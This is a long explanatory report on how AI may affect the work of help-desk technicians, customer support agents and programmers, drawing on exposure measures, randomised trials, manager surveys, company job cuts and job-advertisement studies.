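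An exposure score is evidence only that AI could shorten some tasks, and it is easy to overestimate how much time that would save. Suppose ten help desk technicians each work 40 hours a week and spend 60% of their time on exposed tasks, or 240 hours in total. If AI halves the time those tasks take, it saves 120 hours, the equivalent of three jobs rather than six. AI could save more, since halving the time is only the minimum for a task to count as exposed, but a score of 60% does not mean that 60% of the work will disappear.

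#### Adoption

If the same help desk uses AI for only half of its exposed work, the saving falls to 60 hours, or one and a half jobs. Anthropic found a large gap between possible and actual use in computer and mathematical occupations as a group. AI could in theory do or speed up 94% of tasks, but the use of Claude covered only 33%. The 94% is much higher than the scores in the table above, probably because Anthropic gave full weight to tasks that need added software.

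Laws, incompatible software and the need for a person to check results can slow adoption. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated the authorisation of drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic saw nobody using Claude for it. The gap between rated exposure and observed use is likely to narrow. The usage data date from August and November 2025, and the models and the ways companies use them have changed a great deal since. The 33% also excludes use of other companies' AI systems, so it understates total use.

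#### Who is using the AI

Usage records show what a person asked for, but usually not the person's occupation. BLS warns that neither Anthropic's nor Microsoft's data directly show whether workers in an occupation used AI on the job.

An increase in observed exposure could mean that support staff are becoming more productive, or that their colleagues need them less often. For example, a request for Claude to explain why a printer has stopped responding matches the same support task whether a technician or an accountant sends it. Claude may be helping the technician finish sooner, but the accountant may have fixed the printer without calling the help desk, and only that second use takes work away from the technician.

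A conversation can be matched to a job task even when the AI can't do all of that task. Among user support specialists' tasks, installing and repairing equipment comes up most often in Claude conversations, according to Singulariki. A chatbot cannot replace a broken part, so people are presumably asking for instructions or for help with the software side of the job. The figures don't show whether a technician or somebody else then does the work.

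#### Bundled tasks

All the measures treat a job as a collection of independent tasks, but in practice one task can hold up another. With AI, a technician may need two minutes instead of twenty to diagnose a laptop's faulty memory module, but the laptop's user still can't work until somebody brings a new module. A company that wants a technician in each of three cities may need three people however quickly they diagnose faults.

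Economists disagree about how much workers are protected by the tasks in their jobs that AI doesn't reach. Anthropic's paper cites a model by Gans and Goldfarb in which AI might affect employment only once it has reached every task in a job to some degree. It also cites Hampole and colleagues, who argue that higher average exposure lowers demand for labour, but that the effect is weaker when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can focus on the others. On either view, two occupations with the same exposure score can have different prospects. A call-centre worker who only answers routine questions has fewer other tasks to move to than a technician who also looks after the equipment.

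The measures could also miss parts of a job that nobody lists as a task. An experienced technician may know which manager will ignore an email, or that the accounts system slows down at the end of each month. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that a list of tasks describes a job poorly if such knowledge matters a great deal.

#### Demand

Cheaper or faster support could lead people to ask for more of it, including help with small problems they used to put up with. If requests grew enough, the help desk with ten technicians would keep all ten. Exposure scores don't measure how much requests would grow.

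#### The record of earlier scores

Researchers have tried to identify vulnerable jobs before. Anthropic cites a well-known study that estimated that about a quarter of US jobs were at risk of moving abroad. Ten years later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing healthily.

Frey and Osborne's 2017 estimates of which occupations computers could take over did somewhat better. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago compared them with changes in employment between 2019 and 2024. On average, employment grew by 1.9% in low-risk occupations and shrank by 2.6% in high-risk ones. It shrank most, by 6.3%, in moderate-risk occupations. The pandemic occurred during this period and affected some kinds of work much more than others, so the comparison cannot show how much of the change was due to computers.

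## Whether AI assists support workers or replaces them

In most experiments with support staff, AI suggests replies for a technician to edit and send, whereas the best-known job cuts that employers attribute to AI involve systems that answer users directly.

### An assistant for technical support agents

The best evidence that AI helps less experienced workers comes from a large company that sells business software to small American firms. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answer its customers' technical questions by text chat. These agents are a good match for less-specialised technical workers because half of their chats are about payroll and taxes or account access, and new agents become fully productive in months rather than years. A chat lasts about 40 minutes, and agents spend most of that time working out what is wrong. Most of the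 agents (89%) work outside the US, mainly in the Philippines.

The assistant used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The assistant's developers trained the model further on past support chats and gave extra weight to those of the best agents. During chats, the assistant suggested replies and linked to relevant technical documents, but the customer saw only what the agent chose to send. On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions.

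The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly between autumn 2020 and the following winter, because it had a limited budget and only two people to run the training. As a result, agents on the same team got access in different months. This allowed a difference-in-differences comparison between agents who had just received the assistant and agents who did not have it at the time.

Managers decided which agents got access to the AI tool first, and they tended to pick stronger ones. Comparing each agent with her own earlier results accounts for this, but it would still overstate the effect if managers picked people who were about to improve anyway. A small pilot, in which the company chose participants at random from about 50 agents, gave similar results. But the researchers could not identify the pilot's control group, so they compared participants with all other agents who lacked access.

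Agents resolved an average of 1.97 problems per hour before they had the assistant. Access to it raised this by 0.30, or 15%. Agents finished each chat 3.7 minutes sooner and handled more chats at once. The share of problems they solved and customer satisfaction hardly changed. The gains differed greatly between agents.

| Agents | Change in problems resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| Least skilled fifth | +0.5 (36%) |
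| Most skilled fifth | No significant change |
| Less than one month in the job | +0.7 |
| More than a year in the job | No change |

"Skill" here means an agent's past speed, problems solved and customer ratings. Skill and time in the job mattered separately, so low-skilled agents with long experience also tended to benefit. The best agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems with the assistant than without it, perhaps because accepting an adequate suggestion took less effort than thinking of a better one.

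New support agents who had the AI assistant from the start resolved 2.5 problems per hour after two months. Agents without it took eight to ten months to reach that level.

Technical faults sometimes shut the assistant down for minutes or hours, making it possible to test whether agents had learned from it or only copied its suggestions. During these outages, agents finished chats about 15% to 25% faster than before they first had access. The improvement was small if the outage came one month after they got the assistant and larger after three months. It appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning, but not among those who had often ignored them. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that some agents learned from the assistant.

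A more recent experiment found a similar pattern in less technical work. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents who handle refunds, exchanges and delivery problems for Taobao, a shopping platform owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba gave randomly chosen agents an assistant that diagnosed the customer's issue and proposed a solution. The agents worked faster and got better ratings, but customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days.

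The weakest agents again gained the most. Ratings fell for the top fifth, and more of their customers had to contact support again. Agents in this study handle several chats at once, and those in the top fifth left each customer waiting longer when they had the assistant, which may explain the decline.

Taobao also uses AI to replace human work. A chatbot talks to every customer first, and a human agent may take over if the chatbot cannot solve the problem. The experiment measured how well the agents handled the remaining chats, so its results don't show how many more agents Taobao would need without the chatbot.

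### Trials with IT administrators

Microsoft has run randomised trials of its own AI products with IT administrators. Random assignment makes the comparisons fair, but Microsoft sells these products and its employees designed the tasks, so independent trials would be more convincing.

In the first study, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), Bono and Xu hired 181 freelancers to work on a simulated company's systems. The tasks included finding out why users could not sign in and which settings made a laptop break the company's rules. Half the freelancers could use Microsoft's Security Copilot. Their answers were 34.5% more accurate than the other group's, and they needed 29.8% less time to reach the same accuracy.

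The benefit was greatest for open questions, such as summarising a user's sign-in problems, where Copilot users found 146% more of the relevant facts and took 61% less time. On multiple-choice questions about policy settings, they were not clearly more accurate and took 25% longer. Part of the delay came from the first such question, when they were probably still learning to use the tool for this kind of task.

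This trial doesn't confirm that novices gain most. In sign-in troubleshooting, accuracy rose by 57% among people with up to three years' experience and by 43% among those with more, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. In the device tasks, the more experienced group appeared to save more time (30% compared with 13%), though that difference was not statistically significant either.

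*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) reports a second trial, which tested an AI agent that reviews access policies, the rules for who may sign in and under what conditions. Of the 162 freelancers recruited, 129 had more than three years' experience. Participants with the agent scored 48% higher and needed 43% less time for the same accuracy, so AI can also help experienced workers.

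The hardest task was finding which recommended security rules were missing. On a scale from 0 to 1, freelancers scored 0.15 without the agent and 0.46 with it. The improvement is large, but 0.46 is still too low for an employer to safely leave this security work to a novice with the tool.

Everyone in both trials was new to the simulated company. An administrator who has worked somewhere for ten years already knows many of the facts the AI would find for her, so she might save less time.

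### From faster novices to jobs for novices

AI improves the work of novices the most, but concluding that it will also improve their job prospects requires several further premises.

1. AI raises novices' output more than that of experienced workers.
2. Employers still need a person to handle the requests that novices deal with.
3. Employers use the extra output to handle more requests, rather than to employ fewer people.
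4. If employers do reduce staff, novices do not bear most of the loss.
5. Novices receive some of the benefit, for example through higher pay.

The experiments with chat agents are good evidence for the first premise. The trials with administrators neither confirm nor rule it out.

The second premise is weaker because a system that can suggest a good reply to a novice may soon be good enough to send the reply itself. The assistant in the software company could not have done so reliably, since it normally made no suggestion in 30% to 40% of chats. Current models are much more capable, and the routine requests that new agents usually start with are among the easiest to automate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that firms might respond to their results either by hiring more novices or by developing AI to replace them. Their study had no data on wages, the company's overall demand for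 labour or the skills of the people it hired.

The fourth premise depends on how employers reduce staff. A help desk might have ten novices, who each resolve 1.8 requests per hour, and ten experienced technicians, who each resolve 2.5, for a total of 43 per hour. If AI raises the novices to 2.5 as well, about 17 people can handle the same 43 requests. The manager could dismiss three experienced technicians, since the novices would work as quickly and probably cost less. Novices would then make up a larger share of the staff.

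She could also stop hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre agents leave their jobs each year. At that rate, the help desk loses one person a month and shrinks from 20 to 17 in three months without any dismissals. Three applicants, most likely novices, miss out on jobs there. They would not appear in a study that follows a company's existing agents.

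The fifth premise concerns pay. Managers at the software company estimated that performance bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's earnings. Faster agents could therefore earn more, at least until the company raised its targets.

### How many more requests would keep everyone employed

The third premise depends on how much more support people buy when it becomes cheaper. Economists measure this with the demand elasticity, *e*, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

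Suppose that AI raises each technician's output by 15%, that labour is the only cost of support, and that the employer passes the whole saving on to customers. The price of resolving a request then falls to 1 ÷ 1.15, or about 87% of what it was. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the number of requests is multiplied by 1.15^*e*. Dividing the requests by the higher output per technician gives the change in employment:

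employment factor = 1.15^*e* ÷ 1.15 = 1.15^(*e* − 1)

For example, 100 technicians who each resolve 20 requests a day resolve 2,000 between them. With AI, each resolves 23.

| Demand elasticity | Requests per day | Technicians needed | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 87 | −13% |
| 0.5 | 2,145 | 93 | −7% |
| 1 | 2,300 | 100 | None |
| 2 | 2,645 | 115 | +15% |

The same productivity gain can therefore reduce employment, leave it unchanged or increase it.

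The assumptions make the result more favourable to workers than it is likely to be in practice. If wages are only 60% of the cost of a request and the other costs stay the same, the price falls to 92% of its original level rather than 87%. Demand grows less, so the elasticity has to be about 1.7 rather than 1 for all 100 technicians to keep their jobs. It has to be higher still if the employer keeps part of the saving as profit.

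The calculation also assumes that a technician handles every request. If AI resolved half of them by itself, the number of requests would have to double for technicians to have as many as before. If AI also made technicians 15% faster at the rest, requests would have to reach 2.3 times their original number to keep everyone employed.

#### What is known about the elasticity

The elasticity of demand for support is hard to estimate because support rarely has a price per request. Software companies often include it in a subscription, and employees don't pay when they call the help desk. Getting support mainly takes users' time, which they spend waiting and explaining the problem. AI could greatly reduce that time even if no bill changes.

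Quicker support probably increases demand for some kinds of request more than others. Quicker resets don't make people forget their passwords more often, so demand for resets should hardly grow. Demand for how-to advice and small scripts could grow much more, but these are the tasks AI can most easily do alone, so the increase might create little work for technicians.

Surveys of employers offer only indirect evidence. In October 2025, the research and advisory company Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer service and support managers, and 55% reported stable staffing while handling more customer requests. An elasticity near 1 would produce this result, but so would an increase in the companies' customers. To estimate the elasticity, researchers would need to separate requests that people made because support had become cheaper or faster from those they would have made anyway.

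### What support managers report

Gartner's surveys are the best evidence here from outside the companies that have announced cuts, although Gartner sells advice to the managers it surveys. The surveys cover customer service in general, including billing and returns as well as technical support.

In the October 2025 survey, 20% of managers had reduced the number of agents because of AI. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a figure of 21% from a newer survey of 275 managers. The organisations in that 21% had cut an average of 16.7% of their agents over 18 months. If the other organisations cut nobody because of AI, the average reduction across all those surveyed was about 3.5%, counting large and small organisations equally.

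That figure may miss some of the jobs that disappear without dismissals. In the newer survey, 45% of managers reported a hiring freeze and 39% were moving agents to other parts of the business, while only 20% used forced reductions. Gartner (2026) reports that 63% of managers in the 2025 survey were reducing frontline staff gradually as people left. Far fewer said that AI had already reduced their staff, possibly because some had only just begun and others had reasons besides AI. In the same survey, 31% had laid off staff in response to AI or planned to by early 2027.

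Many agents who stay get different work. In the 2025 survey, 85% of managers were adding tasks to agents' jobs and 75% were moving agents into new roles within customer service. More than half of the managers in the newer survey had hired specialists to support AI projects, but first-line agents may not qualify for those jobs.

In the newer survey, 7% of employers had rehired people after earlier cuts and 11% planned to within 18 months. Gartner analyst Kathy Ross attributes such reversals to companies cutting staff because of what they expected AI to do, before it was proven capable. In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that had cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. The prediction had not yet come true, since the 7% that had rehired is only a third of the 21% that had made such cuts, and some of the rehiring may have followed cuts made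 for other reasons.

Rehiring shows that a company cut too many people for the AI system it had at the time. It is weaker evidence of how many it will need in future, because models have improved quickly.

### What companies say about their own cuts

Individual companies give more detail than the surveys, but they often have reasons to exaggerate what AI has done. A company that sells AI can use its own job cuts as an advertisement, and any company may prefer to tell investors that it is efficient than to admit that it hired too many people.

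#### Salesforce

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, answers its own customers' support questions with Agentforce, an AI product it also sells. In 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he had cut the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). He said AI and people had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with nearly identical customer satisfaction. Salesforce later said AI had handled 2.6 million conversations, 63% of which ended with the problem resolved. The other 37% presumably needed a person or ended without a solution.

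Salesforce said that its number of support cases had fallen and that it no longer needed to fill vacant support engineer posts, according to VCPost's *Salesforce Workforce Shrinks as Marc Benioff Credits AI for Handling Support Calls* (2025). If so, additional requests for help did not make up for the work that AI had taken over. However, Salesforce's customers don't pay per support request, so the fall does not measure the price elasticity of demand for support.

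Salesforce also said it had moved "hundreds" of employees to professional services, sales and customer success, a department that helps clients use their software. Even 900 moves would account for less than a quarter of the 4,000 posts. The company profiles three former support engineers. One had spent more than eight years in technical support and another seven, and both now advise customers as "success architects". The third works on contract renewals. These cases show that experienced support staff can move to other work, but they are poor evidence about people who have just started.

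Moving a worker to sales prevents unemployment, but it still counts as displacement if AI is the reason that Salesforce wants fewer support engineers.

#### Klarna

The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant could do the work of 700 customer service agents. That figure is the assistant's workload expressed as full-time jobs, not the number of people dismissed. The work mostly involves payments rather than technical faults.

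In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began hiring freelance agents so that customers could always reach a person.

This was only a partial reversal. Klarna still did not replace other employees who left, and it planned for the freelancers to eventually replace agents at outsourcing companies, according to Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*. The AI assistant's workload also grew while Klarna hired people for some conversations. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 Klarna equated the assistant's work to that of more than 850 full-time agents.

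#### Other companies

In July 2026 Uber cut nearly 10% of its customer service staff and for the first time directly linked job cuts to its AI strategy, according to *Uber cuts 10% customer service jobs in AI shift* (IANS, 2026). The company was also simplifying its organisation and asking remote staff in the division to move to its main offices, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the jobs would have disappeared without AI. Similar doubts apply to the 2,000 contact-centre posts that the broadcaster Sky cut in 2025, which CXM's *Most Service Leaders Are Expanding Agent Responsibilities, Not Cutting Jobs, Gartner Finds* calls an "AI-led restructuring".

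*What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, says that some layoffs companies attribute to AI seem intended to free money for AI investment or to correct excessive hiring during the pandemic. Human resources executives report that AI's effects are easier to see when companies merge roles or avoid hiring, which fits the hiring freezes in Gartner's survey.

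Amjad Masad, chief executive of Replit, which makes AI coding tools, said in October 2026 that AI agents collect the technical background to the company's support requests, while employees choose the reply and decide whether to ask for a change to the code (EconoTimes, *Replit Describes AI-Assisted Triage for Customer Support Requests*). Here, AI assists the employees who make the decisions. At companies with separate levels of support, though, first-line staff often collect these details before passing a fault to a specialist, so AI that assists the specialist could replace much of the first-line staff's work.

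### Outsourced support in India and the Philippines

Many companies buy support from outsourcing firms in countries with lower wages, particularly India and the Philippines. If AI reduces the number of requests, a client can renew its contract for fewer agents. The lost jobs don't appear in the client's headcount, and a survey of managers in the client's country might miss them. Klarna's plan to replace outsourced agents shows that such losses can occur even while a company is hiring.

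AI could also bring work to these countries. At the American software company, the assistant improved the English of support agents, especially those abroad. A client that had kept its support in the US because of language problems might then move it to Manila. Jobs would shift from American technicians to Filipino agents without any change in the total amount of support work.

#### Job advertisements in South Asia

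The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* provides the most direct evidence on hiring in the region, using a database of 28 million online job advertisements from 2020 to 2025. It compares how advertisements changed after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 in occupations with different levels of exposure to AI. It also separates exposed jobs in which people are likely to remain essential, such as law and teaching, from those in which AI could more easily replace them.

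Advertisements for the jobs most exposed to AI and most replaceable by it fell by around 20% relative to other occupations, according to the World Bank (2025). Advertisements for call-centre agents fell by 24% relative to those for machine operators. Advertisements for exposed jobs in which people remain essential, such as lawyers, followed much the same trend as those for less exposed jobs. This supports the view that AI contributed to the decline, since a general slump in office work would probably have affected lawyers too.

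The timing is less convincing, because the decline began immediately after ChatGPT's release, before most employers could have reorganised their work around it. Outsourcing and technology companies may have been reducing their hiring for other reasons, such as the end of the pandemic boom. The replaceable group also includes software developers and accountants, so the 20% does not describe less-specialised technical workers alone. Advertisements also measure vacancies rather than jobs. A call centre needs fewer advertisements to keep the same number of staff if fewer agents quit, as happened among new agents at the software company after it introduced AI.

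Ohnsorge (2026), the World Bank's chief economist for South Asia, reports in *Jobs, AI, and Trade* that firms in the region's outsourcing sector adopted AI quickly and India's exports of computer services surged, but hiring slowed. She associates AI with higher productivity for experienced workers and less hiring of entry-level workers across the region's labour market.

That finding can be consistent with the experiments with support agents, in which newcomers gained most, because an assistant may help newly hired agents more than anyone else while the employer needs fewer of them. Exports rose while hiring slowed, which also shows that growing sales do not guarantee more jobs. This isn't a clean test of the elasticity, because computer services include software development and other specialised work, which may have produced most of the growth.

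#### Graduates and contact centres in the Philippines

The Philippine outsourcing industry still depends heavily on contact centres, and its revenue grew to $33.9 billion in 2025, according to The Manila Times (2026). The country produces about 850,000 graduates a year, and contact centres have given many of them a first job. The industry association argues that AI is moving Filipino workers to more valuable tasks and creating new roles, such as AI trainer. In its own survey, just over half of firms described their AI adoption as moderate.

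Revenue is a poor guide to whether these graduates will find work. Suppose an outsourcing firm's revenue grows by 10% at unchanged prices while AI raises each agent's output by 15%. The firm needs about 96% of its former staff (1.10 ÷ 1.15). If turnover is high, it could make that cut by hiring fewer graduates for a month or so. New AI trainer jobs would make up for the lost openings only if there were enough of them and firms gave them to beginners.

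The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, estimates that 27.2% of Philippine jobs, or about 12.7 million, are exposed to generative AI. BusinessWorld's *PHL topped ASEAN in GenAI vulnerability* (2026) puts exposure at 21% to 22% in Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam. According to Context.ph's *GenAI exposure puts Philippine jobs at risk*, 3.6% of Philippine jobs, or about 1.7 million, are in the highest-risk category, where displacement is likely. These estimates of exposure don't show how many people have lost work.

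National averages are also a poor guide to contact centres, because they include farmers, builders and shop workers. A World Bank report from August 2026 estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income countries (Business Today, 2026), but these averages across countries have the same problem. An agent in Manila who resets passwords for an American company does much the same work as an agent in Ohio, so her job may be about as easy to automate.

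Poor internet access may delay AI in much of the developing world, but it is unlikely to protect support workers there. According to eTrade for all, a paper by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank finds that people in jobs vulnerable to automation are often already online, even in poor countries. The paper warns that these countries could experience the disruption before the gains in productivity. In any case, when support is outsourced, a client abroad that already has the technology may make the decision to automate.

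## How the effects differ for professional programmers

A programmer and a help-desk technician could lose the same share of their tasks to AI and see their pay move in opposite directions. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argues that the direction depends on how much expertise the remaining tasks require. Pay rises when automation removes a job's easier tasks, because fewer people can do the harder work that remains, and falls when automation removes the harder tasks, because more people can then do the job.

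### Losing easy tasks or hard ones

Suppose a job has four tasks that take one, three, eight and twelve months to learn, so the average learning time is six months. If a machine takes over the one-month task, the average for the other three rises to almost eight months, and the job becomes harder to enter. If it takes over the twelve-month task instead, the average falls to four months and the job becomes easier to enter, even though it has lost a quarter of its tasks in both cases.

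Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting work became more specialised, and *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory work became open to more people, and inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%.

*Expertise* reports the same pattern across US occupations and separates it from the effect of how many tasks a job loses. Losing tasks tends to reduce employment on its own, so a job that becomes easier to enter could still employ fewer people if AI takes over most of its tasks.

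This evidence covers 1977 to 2018, before language models were in wide use. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a newer test by Klein Teeselink and Carey, who studied job advertisements in 39 countries. In jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks, pay rose slightly over the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, which fits the prediction about losing easier tasks.

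Employers have some control over the outcome. The MIT Sloan School of Management points out that a company can build a more specialised job around the remaining expert tasks, or use automation to open a job to more people. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that licensing rules may also keep a job hard to enter even when AI makes the work easier. Programmers and technicians rarely need a licence, but a degree requirement has much the same effect.

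### A developer, a programmer and a technician

The prediction is clearest for a software developer who designs systems. Writing routine code is among the easier parts of her job, which also includes finding out what users need, deciding how the parts of a system should fit together and judging whether it will still work with ten times as many users. If AI writes the routine code, these harder tasks take up more of her time. Companies would then probably employ fewer developers and pay them more, unless cheaper software greatly increases demand. The prediction would change if AI also became good at design.

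A computer programmer who codes to other people's specifications loses her hardest task, writing code, which took her years to learn. On this account, the job should open to more people at lower pay. However, somebody has to check the code, and if that takes as much knowledge as writing it, the job stays as hard to enter as before. There may also be too little work left for a separate job. Programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, and a developer who has already written a detailed specification could give it to an AI agent instead of a programmer.

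The prediction for a help-desk technician's pay depends on which tasks AI takes over. If AI handles password resets and how-to questions, the technician keeps the harder work of fixing unusual faults and deciding who should have access to what, so pay should rise. If AI also diagnoses the faults, it takes over the most skilled part of the job, and the technician may be left replacing cables and following instructions. The assistant that brought new support agents up to speed months sooner reduced the expertise the job required. Pay at a company could rise at first and fall later as its AI improves.

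### Experiments with developers

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types, appeared as a technical preview in June 2021. Early experiments with AI coding assistants, including a 2023 trial of Copilot by Peng and colleagues, found sizeable productivity gains. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) report in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* that the gains were often large for the kind of work that less experienced developers do. These trials are now mostly of historical interest, because the early assistants only suggested code and were not agents.

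METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes two trials with more experienced people (METR, 2026). The participants were open-source developers, who work on software whose code anyone can read and reuse. They listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
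|---|---|---|
| Original group, February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In the first trial, AI made experienced developers slower. Westby and colleagues mention one possible reason, which is that explaining the context to a model can take longer than relying on one's own experience. A developer who has worked on a program for years may know which file to change before she has finished describing the problem.

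The later estimates suggest AI had begun to save time, but both are compatible with no effect. METR thinks they probably understate the savings because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had barred it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

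Such choices can hide most of the benefit. A developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. If AI cuts four to two hours each and the other six to nine hours each, all ten take 62 hours instead of 100, a saving of 38%. If she keeps those four out of the experiment, it covers only the other six and measures a saving of 10%.

METR also had trouble measuring time because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and could not easily say how long each task had taken. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but the follow-up does not show how large the gain has become.

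METR's November 2026 pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, avoided the problem of held-back tasks by giving every participant the same one. They had eight hours to speed up a script that further trains an AI model. Participants with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot had no group without AI, so it cannot show the total time AI saves, but it does show that better models still bring large gains in specialised work.

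The time AI saves is not always worth much to an employer. In a survey, METR (2026) distinguishes between the "speed" workers gain from AI and its "value" to their team or managers. For example, a developer might have an agent build a tool that would have taken her two days by hand, but that she would never have built herself because hardly anyone needs it. Measured by speed, she has saved two days of work, even though the tool adds almost no value.

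### Long tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own researchers use coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between August and mid-October 2026 the agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but in only 25% of those to write code for serving models.

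A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data. Monitoring one means watching for signs of trouble, such as a machine that has stopped responding. Serving code runs the finished model to answer users' requests. It has to work with many other systems and stay fast when demand is high, and some of its faults appear only when thousands of people use it at once. An agent can recognise many known warning signs without understanding the whole system, which probably explains part of the gap.

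Monitoring is also closer to the work of a junior administrator who checks each morning that the backups ran. So even in a highly specialised team, agents do best at a fairly routine task, and less well at building software that must fit into a large, busy system.

The length of a task made less difference than its type. In October, agents completed 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so the increases do not measure improvement in the agents alone.

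A success rate of 46% also saves less than 46% of the labour, because people have to check the agents' work. Suppose 100 assignments would each take a person three hours, or 300 hours in total. If checking takes half an hour per assignment, that is 50 hours, and redoing the 54 failures from scratch takes another 162. The total is 212 hours, a saving of 29%. The saving would be larger if people could reuse parts of the failed attempts.

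Benchmarks may overstate how well AI agents handle long professional tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time. The estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ. A real assignment, for example, may depend on a decision that a colleague never wrote down.

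### Junior and senior staff at firms that adopt AI

If AI mainly takes over the easier parts of professional work, beginners should be affected first. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) test this in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* by comparing firms that have adopted generative AI with firms that have not. The May 2026 version uses LinkedIn résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025, along with almost 200 million job advertisements.

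Hosseini and Lichtinger count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised at least one job for a "GenAI integrator", someone who builds generative AI into the firm's work or operates it there. They search job advertisements for AI keywords, then use a language model to exclude those that only mention AI in passing. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had qualified. These made up 3.7% of the firms studied but about 16% of their employment, because adopters tend to be large.

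From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed parallel trends at firms that adopted generative AI and firms that did not. At the start of 2023, it began to fall at adopting firms relative to non-adopting firms, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopting firms since 2015, and that trend did not change.

A downturn that hit mainly the adopting firms could also have reduced their junior employment, so Hosseini and Lichtinger compare juniors with seniors inside the same firms. Suppose junior jobs shrink by 5% at adopting firms and grow by 2% elsewhere, a gap of 7 percentage points. If senior jobs grow by 6% at adopting firms and 4% elsewhere, senior job growth is 2 points higher at adopting firms. Junior jobs at adopting firms have then fallen by 9 points relative to senior jobs. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affects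 all of a firm's staff equally, but not of a shock that harms only its juniors. The actual estimate was again roughly 9%.

Slower hiring caused most of the decline. Juniors at adopting firms became less likely to leave than those at other firms, and promotions rose only slightly. At adopting firms, junior employment in occupations where AI could do more of the work fell by about 7% relative to those where it could do less.

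After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopting firms' job advertisements for junior staff, but not in those for senior staff. Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign that juniors were taking over some of the seniors' work, although experiments in which AI helps novices most might suggest that they would.

The decline started surprisingly early, within months of ChatGPT's release. The researchers suggest that firms stopped hiring for roles they expected AI to take over soon, but they cannot test this directly. If firms overestimated AI, some of the jobs may return. The researchers also count a firm as a non-adopter if its employees use chatbots without an official project, so the estimated effect is probably too small.

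The 9% figure comes from comparing two groups of firms, so it is not an estimate of jobs lost across the economy. Some of the juniors may have found work at firms that had not adopted AI. The figure also covers juniors in many occupations, so it does not measure the effect on software developers or help-desk staff specifically.

### What employers ask of new developers

Westby and colleagues study software developers using US job advertisements from the data company Lightcast. They class a vacancy as junior if it asks for up to three years of experience and as senior if it asks for four or more. Both kinds of vacancy were falling in the year after ChatGPT's release, but junior vacancies fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones.

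Junior vacancies fell relative to senior ones in both software and other computer and mathematical occupations, but the relative fall was 11% to 13% larger in software. There was no clear change in mechanical engineering, where education and pay are similar but the work is more hands-on. These comparisons matter because a general slump in technical hiring could have hurt beginners most in every field.

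Part of the decline might have occurred because some employers still wanted beginners but stopped stating an experience requirement. Between October 2022 and October 2023, the share of developer vacancies asking for three years of experience or less fell from 20.2% to 14.5%. The share asking for at least four years rose by only 1.3 percentage points, while the share that specified no experience requirement rose from 30.2% to 34.6%. However, the researchers found similar results when they predicted the missing requirements from other details in the advertisements, so this is less likely to explain the whole decline.

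Employers also raised the average experience they required, from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 a year later, or by about four months. The increase came mainly from employers asking for more experience under the same job titles, rather than from companies advertising fewer internships and more posts for lead engineers. When Westby and colleagues held the mix of job titles constant and changed only the experience required under each, the average rose by about 0.35 years. Changing only the mix of titles added about 0.01.

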